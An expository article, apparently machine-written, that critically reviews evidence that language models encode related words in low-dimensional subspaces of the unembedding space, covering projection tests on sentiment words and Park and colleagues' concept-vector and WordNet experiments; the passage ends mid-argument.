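# Evidence that language models encode related words in low-dimensional subspaces of the unembedding space

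## Unembedding vectors, subspaces and projections

Given a text, a large language model assigns each item in a fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next. The last step of this computation uses the unembedding matrix, a table with one vector for each item. Several studies claim that the vectors for words with related meanings, such as words of praise and blame, share a low-dimensional subspace of the full vector space. This claim matters to interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations, because some of its methods assume that such subspaces exist.

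### From tokens to logits

A model's vocabulary consists of tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A capital letter or a leading space makes a different token, so a common word usually has several. In *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) trained small models with a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. The model turns each input token into a vector, a list of d numbers, where d is fixed for the model. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) gives d as 4,096 for many contemporary models.

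Each token's vector then passes through a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains that an attention head takes input from the current position and all earlier positions, while an MLP uses only the current position. Each head and MLP adds its output to the vector it receives, and the running sum at a token position is called the residual stream.

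Inside an attention head, four matrices divide the work. Query and key matrices fix how much weight each earlier position gets, a value matrix fixes what information moves from there, and an output matrix turns the result back into a vector of d numbers, in the account that *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) gives. So the final state h at the last position is a plain sum:

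h = (initial token vector) + (outputs of all attention heads) + (outputs of all MLPs)

To predict the next token, the model takes the inner product of h with every row of the unembedding matrix W_U. The row for token t is that token's unembedding vector, w_t. The inner product of h and w_t, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, is the token's logit, or raw score.

logit of t = w_t · h

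A logit is large when h is long, when w_t is long, or when the two point in similar directions. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. A token whose logit exceeds another's by 2 is about 7.4 times as probable, whether the two logits are 3 and 1 or 103 and 101.

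Because h is a sum, each logit is a sum too. A head that outputs the vector a contributes w_t · a to the logit of t, and computing this number for many heads is called direct logit attribution (DLA). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the final state passes through a normalisation step before it is multiplied by W_U. That step rescales the stream as a whole, so a head's contribution depends somewhat on what all the other components added.

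A model also needs a matrix that turns input tokens into vectors. Many smaller models use their unembedding matrix for this too, which is called weight tying. In *Kronecker Embeddings*, Shravan (2026) lists Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 among them, and Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3 among the models that keep two separate matrices. For models with separate matrices, *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) warns against applying findings about one matrix to the other. This is less of a concern with tied matrices, since Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* that they resemble the unembedding matrices of comparable untied models more than those models' input matrices.

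Much of the interest in related words comes from in-context learning, in which a model does a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. A prompt for sorting film reviews might be "The plot dragged. Sentiment: negative. A joy from start to finish. Sentiment: positive. I would watch it again. Sentiment:". To continue with "positive", the model must give both label words higher logits than the tens of thousands of other tokens, and give "positive" a higher logit than "negative". Both requirements depend on how h lies relative to the unembedding vectors of the two labels.

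### Span and orthogonal projection

The span of a set of vectors is the set of all vectors one can make by multiplying each by a number and adding the results. One nonzero vector spans a line through the origin, and two that point along different lines span a plane. A set of k vectors spans a k-dimensional subspace if the vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others. Otherwise, the subspace has fewer than k dimensions.

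Take a vector v outside the span. The orthogonal projection of v is the point in the span closest to it, and what remains, v minus its projection, stands at right angles to every vector in the span. This condition yields the formula. Put the k independent vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix A, with d rows. The projection is some combination Ac of the columns, and the remainder must have inner product zero with each of them:

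Aᵀ(v − Ac) = 0, so c = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀv, and the projection is Pv with P = A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ

Independence is what makes AᵀA invertible. (The same formula appears in Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, for a matrix that has the word vectors as rows. It works only with the vectors as columns.)

For example, suppose two labels have unembedding vectors (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and we project v = (3, 2, 2) onto the subspace they span. The inner products of v with the label vectors are 5 and 4. Each label vector has inner product 2 with itself and 1 with the other, so the coefficients of the projection satisfy 2c₁ + c₂ = 5 and c₁ + 2c₂ = 4, which gives c₁ = 2 and c₂ = 1. The projection is therefore 2(1, 0, 1) + (0, 1, 1) = (2, 1, 3), and the remainder, (1, 1, −1), is at right angles to both label vectors.

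By Pythagoras, the squared length of v, 17, is the sum of the squared lengths of the projection, 14, and the remainder, 3. The projection norm is the length of the part of v inside the span, which is √14, or about 3.74. That is 91% of v's total length of 4.12, or 82% when both lengths are squared. Squared shares are easier to work with because the shares inside and outside the span sum to one.

Replacing v with its projection leaves the inner products with the two labels at 5 and 4. In general, a vector's contribution to the logits of a set of words depends only on its projection onto the span of those words' unembedding vectors. The rest of the vector may still raise or lower the logits of other words, including related ones.

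### How much a random subspace captures

In this example, 82% is not very much, because a plane takes up two of the three dimensions. An r-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space, drawn at random with no direction favoured, captures on average r/d of a vector's squared length, which here is two thirds.

As part of a proof, Yang and colleagues show that the share of a vector's squared length that lies in a random r-dimensional subspace follows a Beta distribution with parameters r/2 and (d − r)/2. Rotating the whole space changes no lengths or angles, so one can rotate the random subspace onto the first r coordinate axes. The vector then points in a random direction and its d squared coordinates have equal averages, so r of them make up r/d of the total on average.

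With realistic sizes, the baseline is tiny. In a 4,096-dimensional space, two random directions capture on average 0.05% of a vector's squared length. Seventeen capture 0.4%, with a standard deviation of about 0.14 percentage points, so a share of 2% would be far outside the range of chance. However, such an overlap does not prove that two words are related.

### The common mean

The r/d baseline assumes that directions are spread evenly through the space, but unembedding vectors are not. Their average, called the common mean, is well away from zero, and it is a component that all the words share regardless of meaning. In *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) measured its length in models they trained with Adam, the standard training algorithm. It was 0.63 to 0.82 times the average length of an unembedding vector in models with 125 to 760 million parameters,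 and 0.40 to 0.45 times in models with 1.3 and 2.6 billion.

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trace the shift to the way Adam scales its updates. At each training step, the vector of the token that actually came next moves towards the final state h, and every other token's vector moves away from h in proportion to the probability the model had given that token. These updates sum to zero, so under plain gradient descent the mean would stay where it was. But Adam divides each vector's update by a running measure of that vector's past gradients, which magnifies the updates of rare tokens, so the updates no longer cancel and the mean drifts. When Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk made all tokens share one scaling factor, the ratio fell to between 0.01 and 0.03 in the smaller models and between 0.03 and 0.14 in the larger ones, which is good evidence that Adam's separate scaling of each vector causes the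 shift. They also cite work in which untied models had more evenly spread vectors, so it seems safest to measure the mean in a given commercial model rather than assume its size.

The mean shared by all unembedding vectors can increase the overlap between unrelated words. Suppose, as an idealisation, that every unembedding vector has length 1 and is the sum of the common mean, of length 0.4, and a private part orthogonal to the mean and to every other word's private part. The words then share only the mean, yet the span of 17 of their vectors captures about 12% of the squared length of an eighteenth, about thirty times the r/d baseline. With a mean of length 0.8, the figure is 62%. A researcher who compared these figures with r/d alone would wrongly conclude that the words share a semantic subspace.

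The overlap also has no effect on prediction. Subtracting the mean μ from every unembedding vector lowers every logit by the same amount, μ · h, and since softmax depends only on differences between logits, the output probabilities do not change. Stollenwerk and colleagues base their training method on this fact. It is also a reason to remove the mean before comparing words, as Shravan does. Some studies also adjust for unequal variance across directions, by whitening the vectors or using a "causal inner product".

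### Three readings of the claim

The sentence "related words lie in a low-dimensional subspace" can mean at least three things, and they differ greatly in strength.

(a) Any k vectors span at most k dimensions, so the unembedding vectors of k words do too. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the vectors for "positive" and "teapot" span a plane, just as those for "positive" and "negative" do. The bound is therefore not evidence that the words are related in meaning.

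(b) The unembedding vector of each word in a related group lies largely within the span of the other words' vectors. This could easily be false. If true, it would mean that the span of the listed words' vectors also covers related words missing from the list.

The unembedding vectors of a large group of related words lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than there are words. For example, the vectors for five hundred evaluative adjectives might lie almost entirely within a twenty-dimensional subspace.

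If (c) holds for a group, a left-out member will usually fall near the span of the rest, so (b) tends to hold too. But (b) can hold without (c). Suppose a hundred words share one component that accounts for half of each word's squared length, and the remaining parts are orthogonal to one another. The span of ninety-nine of the words captures almost half of the hundredth's squared length, which is a large overlap, but the remaining parts still span about a hundred dimensions.

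Both (b) and (c) are empirical, and both need a control group in which the same measurement is made on an equal number of unrelated words. The numbers must match because the span of more vectors generally captures more of any word's vector. For example, 4,096 independent vectors span the whole of a 4,096-dimensional space, so every word's vector lies entirely within their span. For (c), the control also accounts for the common mean, which alone puts roughly a sixth to two thirds of the total squared length along a single direction, if the ratios that Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk report are typical.

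The choice of control group also matters. Tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary include word fragments and rare strings, whereas a list of sentiment adjectives contains neither. In the models that Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained with standard Adam, the correlation between a vector's length and its token's frequency was between −0.41 and −0.66, so frequency clearly affects the geometry. Spelling within the related group can also mislead. In the input tables of six models, Shravan found that a word's nearest neighbours were mostly the same word with different capitalisation or a leading space. A related group that contained both "positive" and "Positive" might therefore pass the left-out test mostly because of spelling rather than sentiment.

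Even a well-controlled difference does not establish how large the overlap is. If the span of a word's relatives captures 30% of its vector's squared length and the span of unrelated words captures 10%, the related words share something, but 70% of the squared length lies outside their span, so the vector does not lie largely within it. This matters for task subspace logit attribution, the method Yang and colleagues use to rank attention heads, because it uses the span of a few label words to represent a whole task. A head that promotes "favourable" rather than "positive" should then still score highly, but this can be relied on only if the vector of "favourable" lies largely in the span of the labels used in the prompt.

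## A direct test with sentiment words

Task subspace logit attribution (TSLA) assumes that the span of a few label words also covers other words that could have served as labels. Yang and colleagues cite two earlier studies for the underlying assumption that related words share low-dimensional subspaces, and they test it in an appendix on 18 sentiment words. Their test uses the unembedding vectors of individual words, without averaging over word groups or running any text through the model. This makes the test easy to follow, but the result depends heavily on the choice of words.

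### Procedure and result

Nine of the words express approval (positive, favourable, pleasing, enjoyable, satisfying, delightful, uplifting, entertaining, excellent) and nine express disapproval (negative, unfavourable, disappointing, unpleasant, dissatisfying, distasteful, depressing, regrettable, terrible). For each word t, Yang and colleagues compute two projection norms:

related norm = ‖P₁w_t‖, where P₁ projects onto the span of the other 17 sentiment words' vectors

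control norm = ‖P₂w_t‖, where P₂ projects onto the span of the vectors of 17 tokens drawn at random from the full vocabulary

P₁ projects onto the related-word span. This span must exclude the tested word, because a vector always lies in the span of any set that contains it. If sentiment words share a subspace, the related norm should be larger than the control norm.

The test covered six models: Llama3-8B, Llama3.1-8B and Llama3.2-3B from Meta, Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-32B from Alibaba, and Yi-34B from the Chinese company 01.AI. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. With 18 words per model, this makes 108 comparisons. The paper plots both norms for every word and describes the related norms as "substantially larger", but does not quantify the gap in the text.

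Projection norms can look more impressive than they are. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) reports that the residual stream of Llama-3-8B has 4,096 dimensions, so 17 random directions would capture 0.4% of a vector's squared length. The projection norm expected by chance is the square root of this share, or 6.4% of the vector's length. The control norms are probably well above this, because random tokens share the common mean. A mean 0.4 times as long as a typical vector would be enough to raise them to about 35%.

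### What the p-values measure

Yang and colleagues applied a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to each model. The test ranks the 18 differences between related and control norm by absolute size, from 1 (smallest) to 18 (largest), then sums the ranks of the positive and negative differences separately. If relatedness had no effect, each rank would be equally likely to belong to a positive or a negative difference, and the two sums would usually be similar. The two-sided p-value is the probability, under this assumption, of sums at least as unequal as those observed, in either direction.

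Suppose there were only three words, too few for the test to give a significant result, with differences of +0.30, +0.10 and −0.05. Ranked by absolute size, these are 3, 2 and 1, so the positive ranks add up to 5 and the negative ones to 1. Four of the eight possible sign patterns give a split at least this uneven, so p is 0.5.

With 18 words there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 patterns. Only two put every rank on the same side, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/262,144, or 7.63 × 10⁻⁶. Three of the six models have this p-value. The table below lists the reported p-values, and its last two columns are inferred from them.

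| Model | p-value | Sum of opposing ranks | Words with larger related norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 7.63 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 18 |
| Qwen2-7B | 7.63 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.63 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 18 |
| Llama3-8B | 1.96 × 10⁻⁴ | 0 | 18 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 1.96 × 10⁻⁴ | 0 | 18 |
| Yi-34B | 7.37 × 10⁻⁴ | 8 | 15 to 17 |

The inference is straightforward for the first three models. For the others, it depends on the software having used a normal approximation, which replaces the count of sign patterns with a bell curve. Without ties, every exact p-value is a whole multiple of 7.63 × 10⁻⁶. The values 1.96 × 10⁻⁴ and 7.37 × 10⁻⁴ are not, but both fit the approximation. If relatedness had no effect, each rank sum would have a mean of 85.5 and a standard deviation of about 22.96. When all 18 differences have the same sign, one of the sums is zero, which is 3.72 standard deviations below the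 mean and gives a two-sided p-value of 1.96 × 10⁻⁴. So all 18 differences probably had the same sign for Llama3-8B and Llama3.1-8B too. Statistical programs often switch to the approximation when two differences tie, which may be why only some of the models have exact values.

For Yi-34B, the reported value corresponds to opposing ranks that add up to 8. A single word with the eighth-smallest difference would produce this sum, and so would three words ranked 1, 3 and 4, but the ranks of four words would add up to at least 10. If this is right, at least 105 of the 108 comparisons went the predicted way, and the p-values for the Qwen models are 26 times smaller than the one for Llama3-8B only because of how the software calculated them.

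The difference is very consistent in direction, but we can infer little about its size from the p-value. Because the test uses ranks, if the related-word span captures more of every vector's squared length than the random span does, the p-value is the same whether the shares are 60% and 5% or 13% and 12%.

The p-values are also valid only if the 18 differences are independent, and they are not. Any two of the related-word spans have 16 words in common. Also, if the vectors for "positive" and "negative" lie close together, both words are likely to count as successes. The real probability of all 18 differences having the same sign by chance is therefore higher than 1 in 131,000, though it is hard to say by how much. The six models are not six independent replications either, since three belong to the Llama 3 family and two to the Qwen family.

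### Weaknesses of the control

Random tokens differ from sentiment adjectives in much more than meaning. All 18 sentiment words are ordinary English adjectives, while a random draw from the vocabulary yields few adjectives. Seven of the sentiment words end in "-ing" and four in "-able", and two of the pairs, favourable/unfavourable and satisfying/dissatisfying, share a stem. Adjectives can follow many of the same phrases, so a language model is likely to give them similar vectors whatever they mean. The related norm could therefore be larger just because the related words are adjectives.

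Frequency is another possible cause, since common tokens may share directions regardless of meaning. It could also matter by affecting how much of the common mean a vector contains. The link between frequency and vector length does not matter by itself, because a span depends only on the directions of its vectors.

Suppose all vectors have length 1, each sentiment word has a component of 0.4 along the common mean, each random token has a component of 0.2, and the vectors are otherwise orthogonal. The related-word span then captures about 12% of a sentiment word's squared length, and the random span about 7%. Every sentiment word would show the predicted difference, and the signed-rank test would return its smallest possible p-value, even though the words shared no sentiment-related component. If the two components were swapped, the control would be too strict. Yang and colleagues did not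 remove the mean, so it could have distorted the comparison in either direction.

It is also unclear what some of the vectors represent. The projection needs one vector per word, but tokenizers split many less common words, probably including "dissatisfying" and "distasteful". The appendix does not explain how the authors handled such words. If they used the first piece, the vector for "unfavourable" might be the vector for "un", which has no particular connection with sentiment. If "unpleasant" began with the same piece, the two words would have identical vectors, and each would lie in the other's span. Averaging the pieces would avoid this, but the average is not the unembedding vector of any token. Since the Llama, Qwen and Yi models use different tokenizers, the 18 vectors may not represent the same pieces of text in every model.

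A smaller concern is that the two largest models, Qwen2.5-32B and Yi-34B, ran in 4-bit form, which stores most of a model's weights at low precision. Even if this affected the unembedding matrix, rounding errors would more likely weaken an overlap than create one.

The test also covers only one semantic field, sentiment. Yang and colleagues apply TSLA to seven classification datasets, and only two of them, SST-2 and MR, use the labels "positive" and "negative". TREC, which sorts questions by type of answer, uses "abbreviation", "entity", "description", "human", "location" and "number". It is not obvious which other words should count as related to these six, or that the six are closely related to each other. Three of the other datasets use "true" and "false", two of them with "maybe" added, and the last uses "subjective" and "objective". Sentiment adjectives are a favourable case because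 the language has many near-synonyms for praise and blame, so a result for them may not carry over to the other labels.

### Overlap without a low-dimensional subspace

If the result held up under a better control, it would support reading (b), that each word's vector lies largely within the span of the others, as far as the size of the norms allows. It would not establish reading (c), that the whole group lies close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than there are words.

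The word list shows why. It consists of nine pairs of words with roughly opposite meanings. Opposites tend to appear in the same contexts ("the reviews were mostly ..."), so each word's vector quite plausibly resembles that of its opposite. Suppose this is the only resemblance, so that vectors from different pairs are orthogonal, and suppose each vector has length 1 and an inner product of 0.5 with its opposite. The related-word span then captures 25% of each word's squared length, sixty times the chance level in Llama3-8B, and all 18 words pass the test.

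But sentiment has no low-dimensional subspace in this example. The best single direction captures 8% of the group's total squared length, and capturing 90% takes 15 dimensions. If all 18 vectors were orthogonal, 17 would be needed, so the overlap within pairs reduces the number needed by only two. The span of "positive" and "negative" would also capture none of "favourable".

Even a perfect score would not show that the 18 vectors lie in a subspace of far fewer than 18 dimensions. For example, 18 vectors can point from the centre of a regular figure to its 18 corners, as three vectors can point from the centre of an equilateral triangle to its corners. They add up to zero, so each one is minus the sum of the other 17 and lies entirely within their span, but together they still spread evenly over 17 dimensions.

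Reading (b) is more relevant to TSLA. However, the method often has only two labels, and the span of 17 words can cover much more than the span of two.

### A stronger test

A stronger test would use larger groups of words from several fields, including the labels of tasks other than sentiment classification. Each word should be a single token in every model and appear in only one spelling, and no two words should share a stem. One could then project each word onto the span of its related words twice, once with its opposite included and once without. If leaving out the opposite removed most of the overlap, the words would resemble each other in pairs rather than as a group.

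Before any projection, the experimenter should subtract the mean of the whole vocabulary from every vector. Subtracting the mean of the 18 tested words instead would make their vectors add up to zero, and the related-word span would then capture 100% of every word, as with the regular figure. The same would happen with any 18 tokens, however unrelated.

The controls should match the sentiment words in number, frequency and form. Adjectives such as "portable", "revolving" and "annual" have similar endings or grammar but express little approval or disapproval. A second control could use words related to each other but not to sentiment, such as adjectives for shapes, to test whether a sentiment word overlaps more with other sentiment words than with any other coherent group. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* uses similar controls, with random subspaces and subspaces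 of matched rank, which have the same number of dimensions as the tested subspace.

One random draw per word is not enough either, because a single set of 17 tokens may be unusual. With a thousand matched sets, the experimenter could report the share of squared length that the related words capture alongside the range for the controls. For an overall p-value, it would be better to treat the whole word list as a single observation. The experimenter would project each of the 18 sentiment words onto the span of the other 17, average the shares captured, and repeat this for 999 matched lists of 18 words. If the sentiment list had the highest average of the thousand, p would be 0.001. This is much larger than 7.63 × 10⁻⁶, but it does not depend on treating overlapping comparisons as independent.

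To test reading (c), an experimenter could split several hundred evaluative words into two halves and use the singular value decomposition to find, for every r, the r-dimensional subspace that captures the most squared length in the first half. The experimenter would then plot the percentage of the second half's squared length that each subspace captures against r. If (c) is true, this curve should rise steeply and level off near 100% while r is still far below the number of words, and the curve for matched control words should rise much more slowly.

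The split matters because a subspace fits the words used to compute it better than it fits new ones. For 18 orthogonal vectors of equal length, the best nine-dimensional subspace captures half of the total squared length, even though the vectors have nothing in common. Opposites such as "pleasant" and "unpleasant" should stay in the same half, because otherwise their resemblance would look like evidence that the subspace generalises to new words. The height at which the curve levels off also matters. If it levelled off at 40% after ten dimensions, evaluative words would share a low-dimensional component, but most of each word's vector would lie outside it.

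## Concept vectors estimated from labelled word groups

In a second line of evidence, researchers compute a single vector from a list of words that express a concept, rather than projecting one word onto the span of others. They then check whether the vector also fits held-out words. This work began with contrasting concepts, such as male and female.

### Directions from pairs of words

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, start from pairs of words that differ in one respect. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, and so do "man" and "woman". If a model represents this contrast linearly, the differences w_queen − w_king and w_woman − w_man should point in the same direction, though perhaps with different lengths. To estimate the direction, one averages the differences over n pairs:

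v = (1/n) × sum over pairs of (w_female word − w_male word)

The direction v matters for prediction because the logit of "queen" exceeds that of "king" by (w_queen − w_king) · h. If the difference between unembedding vectors is a positive multiple of v for every word pair, the sign of v · h determines which word of each pair is more probable.

Park, Choe and Veitch tested 27 contrasts between words in Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. For each word pair, they estimated the contrast's direction from the other pairs, then projected the difference between the left-out pair's unembedding vectors onto that direction. As a control, they also projected the differences for 100,000 random word pairs. The left-out differences aligned with the direction much better than the random ones for every contrast except thing/part.

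Most of these contrasts have little to do with semantic fields. Seventeen concern grammar or spelling (singular/plural, lower case/upper case), four concern languages and one concerns word frequency. The other five are small/big, thing/colour, country/capital, male/female and thing/part, which was unsuccessful. Subtracting one word's vector from the other's also removes whatever the two words have in common. The difference between "king" and "queen" does not include the royalty they share, so a consistent gender direction is not evidence that "king", "queen" and "duke" have overlapping vectors.

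### The causal inner product and whitening

Comparing two such directions requires an inner product, but training does not determine which one to use. If we replace every unembedding vector w_t with Aw_t + β and the final state h with (Aᵀ)⁻¹h, where A is any invertible matrix and β is any vector, all logits change by the same amount. The output probabilities therefore stay the same, but the angles between unembedding vectors can change. Park, Choe and Veitch conclude that there is no obvious reason to expect angles in the original coordinates to reflect meaning.

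"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" proposes a causal inner product, which is one under which causally separable concepts have orthogonal directions. Two concepts are causally separable if either can vary without the other, as language and gender can in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". English/French and English/Russian are not separable, because a word cannot be both French and Russian.

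To find such an inner product, they assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary: learning that a randomly chosen word is French reveals almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads to a formula that uses only the unembedding matrix:

⟨u, v⟩_C = uᵀΣ⁻¹v, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors

The assumption still leaves d positive numbers free, and Park, Choe and Veitch set them all to 1 without claiming a principled reason.

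In practice, it is easier to transform the vectors once and then use the ordinary inner product. This is whitening:

g_t = Σ^(−1/2)(w_t − μ) for each token, and ℓ = Σ^(1/2)h for the final state

Here ℓ · g_t = h · w_t − h · μ, so the model's predictions do not change.

For example, suppose that a vocabulary's vectors have variance 4 along the first axis and variance 1 along the second, and that the two coordinates are uncorrelated. The vectors (2, 1) and (2, −1), measured from the mean, have a cosine of 0.6. Whitening halves the first coordinate, giving the orthogonal vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). The original similarity came from the first axis, along which vectors across the whole vocabulary vary a lot.

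Whitening removes the common mean, which could have distorted the test on sentiment words, and gives the vocabulary a variance of 1 in every direction. In LLaMA-2, most of the 27 directions were nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product, but the verb-form directions overlapped more with each other, as did the language directions. Adding the directions to the model's final state also changed its predictions. As Park, Choe and Veitch added more of the male/female direction after "Long live the", "queen" became the most probable next word and "king" dropped out of the top five.

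### A vector for a feature without an opposite

Many concepts, such as "animal", have no natural opposite, so there are no pairs of words that differ only in whether they name an animal. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, therefore define an animal vector by its effect on the output. Adding it to the model's final state must make animal words more probable without changing the relative odds of two animal words or of two non-animal words.

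These requirements fix what the vector has to look like. Adding ℓ_animal to the whitened final state raises the logit of token t by ℓ_animal · g_t. The odds between "dog" and "parrot" stay the same only if the increase is equal for both, so all animal words must have the same inner product with ℓ_animal. All other words must share a second, lower value, and a suitable choice of origin makes that value zero:

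ℓ_animal · g_t = b for every animal word t, and 0 for every other token, with b > 0

This theorem applies to any vector that meets the requirements, but it does not guarantee that one exists. If the vocabulary had no more tokens than the space has dimensions, such a vector would exist for almost any arbitrary set of tokens. But Gemma-2B, the Google model used in the main experiments, has about 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions. The formula therefore gives about 256,000 equations with 2,048 unknowns, so even an approximate solution would be informative.

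To estimate the vector from a list of words, Park and colleagues compute the mean m of the words' whitened vectors and the covariance matrix C of those vectors around it. The estimate is a variant of linear discriminant analysis:

u = C⁺m / ‖C⁺m‖, and ℓ_w = (u · m)u

The pseudo-inverse of the covariance matrix, C⁺, gives less weight to directions in which the listed words differ more. A standard shrinkage method stabilises the covariance estimate, because a list has far fewer words than the space has dimensions. When the plain mean m was used as the concept vector instead, the projections of individual words onto it varied more.

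### Categories and hierarchies

A category such as {mammal, bird, fish, reptile} has one vector for each member. Park and colleagues represent the category by the polytope with these vectors as its corners. Subtracting the average of k vectors from each one makes them add up to zero, so they span at most k − 1 dimensions. Like the bound in reading (a), this holds for any k vectors, related or not.

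Park and colleagues further assume that the model can produce any probability distribution over the k members, and argue that the corners then form a simplex (a triangle for three members, a tetrahedron for four). A simplex spans k − 1 dimensions, the most that k points can span, so it is not a sign of compression. Four categories that shared an unusually small subspace would lie in a plane or on a line.

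If the theory holds, all bird words have the same projection onto the subspace spanned by the differences between corners, and all fish words share a different one. Hundreds of animal words would then project to only a handful of points, though their vectors could still differ in any way outside this subspace.

For hierarchies, Park and colleagues predict a particular right angle. The animal vector should not change the odds of a mammal against other animals, and ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal is the vector for precisely this contrast. Hence:

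ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0

The mammal vector itself is not orthogonal to the animal vector. Suppose ℓ_animal = (2, 0, 0), ℓ_mammal = (2, 1, 0) and ℓ_bird = (2, 0, 1). The difference between mammal and animal, (0, 1, 0), is at right angles to the animal vector, while mammal and bird have a cosine of 0.8 because both contain the whole animal vector. The prediction thus implies that related categories share a component. (*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026), as its title indicates, traces such geometry to the statistics of text.)

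### The WordNet experiment

Park and colleagues took their word lists from WordNet, a database that arranges the senses of English words in a hierarchy. They used 593 noun groups and 364 verb groups, and repeated the noun tests on LLaMA-3-8B.

For each group, Park and colleagues estimated the concept vector ℓ_w from 70% of the words and tested it on the other 30%. The score of a word with unembedding vector g_t is g_t · ℓ_w / ‖ℓ_w‖², which should be 1 for members of the group and 0 for other words. The training words average 1 by construction. In Gemma-2B, the held-out words also scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When the unembedding vectors were shuffled, so that each token received some other token's vector, the held-out scores fell to around 0. The results were similar for most verb groups in Gemma-2B and most noun groups in LLaMA-3-8B.

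Shuffling has the same weakness as the random tokens in Yang and colleagues' test, because it destroys every resemblance between the words of a group, including part of speech and frequency. However, the vectors of noun groups that are close together in WordNet, such as two kinds of animal, also had higher cosine similarities than those of groups far apart. Part of speech cannot explain this pattern, because all the groups consist of nouns. Words that appear in two groups cannot explain it either, because shuffling kept these overlaps but removed the similarity between sibling groups.

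Spelling is harder to rule out in the held-out test. The lists include plurals and capitalised forms, so "Tiger" may help to predict "tiger" unless all forms of a word stay on the same side of the split. Even one such relative can raise a held-out word's score substantially. Suppose a list has 50 training words with orthogonal vectors of equal length, and the concept vector is their plain mean. A held-out word that has a cosine of 0.5 with one training word and is orthogonal to the rest scores 0.5. With two such relatives, such as the plural and the capitalised form, it scores 1.

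The example also shows that a word can score 1 even when little of its vector lies along the concept vector. All 50 training words score exactly 1, although the concept vector accounts for only 2% of the squared length of each word's vector.

Another of Park and colleagues' tests gives a rough idea of the actual share. They took the difference between two parent vectors, such as animal minus plant, normalised it and added it to the final state. They computed the resulting change in the logit difference between words from the two parent groups, and between words from two groups lower in the hierarchy. This change is the inner product of the added vector with the difference between two word vectors, so it does not depend on the text. The table gives means and standard deviations over all word pairs.

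| Direction added | Change between the parent groups | Child groups | Change between the child groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal, reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal, food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete, player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

A change of 5.13 multiplies the odds of an animal word relative to a plant word by about 170. The odds between mammals and reptiles hardly change on average, as the theory predicts, but almost any direction would give this second result. Whitened vectors have a variance of 1 in every direction, so the difference between two random tokens has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1.41 along any vector of length 1. The figures for the child groups are close to these values.

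If "normalised" means scaled to length 1, the same property allows an estimate of how much of the difference between two words each direction accounts for. In 2,048 dimensions, the difference between two random whitened vectors has an average squared length of 4,096. The plant-to-animal direction accounts for 5.13² of this, or 0.6%, and the scientist-to-contestant direction for 5%. A random direction would account for 0.05%. The shared component is clearly present, but nearly all of the difference between an animal word and a plant word lies in other directions. The vectors were estimated from the full lists, with no words held out, so the shares are probably larger than they would be for new words. Whitening also stretches directions in which the vocabulary varies little, so the shares in the original coordinates could be quite different.

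Park and colleagues measured the cosine between each parent vector and the difference between the child and parent vectors. It was close to 0 throughout the hierarchy, as predicted, but not when the vectors were centred without being whitened.

### The objection from nonsense groups and random matrices

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025) that the orthogonality and polytopes would appear in almost any setting. They reran Park and colleagues' code with three changes.

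First, they replaced the animals with emotions. They expected words for joy to project negatively onto the sadness vector, since joy and sadness are opposites, but the projections clustered around zero. Next, they made up five categories of about a hundred unrelated objects each. These nonsense groups showed the same right angles as the animals and also formed a simplex. Third, they kept the animal words but replaced the trained unembedding matrix with a random one, and again got similar plots.

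The emotion result is less of a problem for Park and colleagues' theory than the other two, because the theory says that every word outside the sadness group, whether "joy" or "table", should project to zero on the sadness vector. But Golechha and colleagues are right that a representation in which opposites look merely unrelated is inconvenient for steering a model from one to the other.

A proof in two cases supports the experiments. Let N be the number of tokens and d the number of dimensions. If N is no larger than d, whitening can make all the token vectors orthogonal and equal in length, removing all information about their original geometry. Suppose the token vectors are the rows of a matrix X and the mean is not subtracted. The inner products between whitened tokens are then the entries of X(XᵀX/N)⁺Xᵀ, which is N times the identity matrix whenever the rows are linearly independent.

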